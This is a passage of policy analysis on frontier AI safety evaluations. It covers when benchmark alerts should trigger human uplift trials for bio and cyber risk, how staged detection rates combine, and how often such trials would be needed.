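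Outsiders can't tell whether the alert comes early enough unless they know where the danger begins. Stelling and colleagues criticised Google for defining its critical levels by a "heightened risk of severe harm" without explaining those words.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose uplift forecasts, which would work as a similar alert. They suggest basing the forecasts on different benchmarks for each danger, such as biology exams and instruction-following tests for biological risk, and programming and hacking tests for cyber risk. This would also give designers a reason to build benchmarks that predict what people can do, instead of ones that are merely hard for models.

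The alert has to come early enough for the trial to finish before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a developer considers a time horizon of 100 hours dangerous, horizons double every 3.6 months, and a trial takes eight months. The horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(8/3.6), or about 4.7, during the trial, so the alert should go off at a horizon of about 21 hours, which public models have already passed. If the trial took only two months, the alert could be set at 68 hours, which would reduce the number of false alarms.

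Adding stages can also make a dangerous model easier to miss. If the alert catches 90% of dangerous models and the trial detects 80% of those, the developer will catch only 72% overall. The developer can do better by applying safeguards as soon as the alert goes off and lifting them only if the trial shows that uplift is below the chosen limit. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing that test by luck, the developer would keep safeguards on about 86% of dangerous models. The safeguards would also be in place during the months the trial takes.

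A staged system, in which a benchmark score triggers an uplift trial, still needs benchmarks hard enough that some new models score below the trigger. Every recent leading model has passed Anthropic's mark on the Virology Capabilities Test, so using that mark as the trigger would mean a trial for every release. At the rate Anthropic published system cards in the summer of 2026, that would be about 15 trials a year. A developer could run a trial for one model and treat similar successors as equally dangerous, but it would need a rule for when a successor is different enough to need its own trial. It could, for example, repeat the trial after a set rise in capability or a fixed time, whichever comes first, so that a series of small improvements can't postpone it indefinitely.
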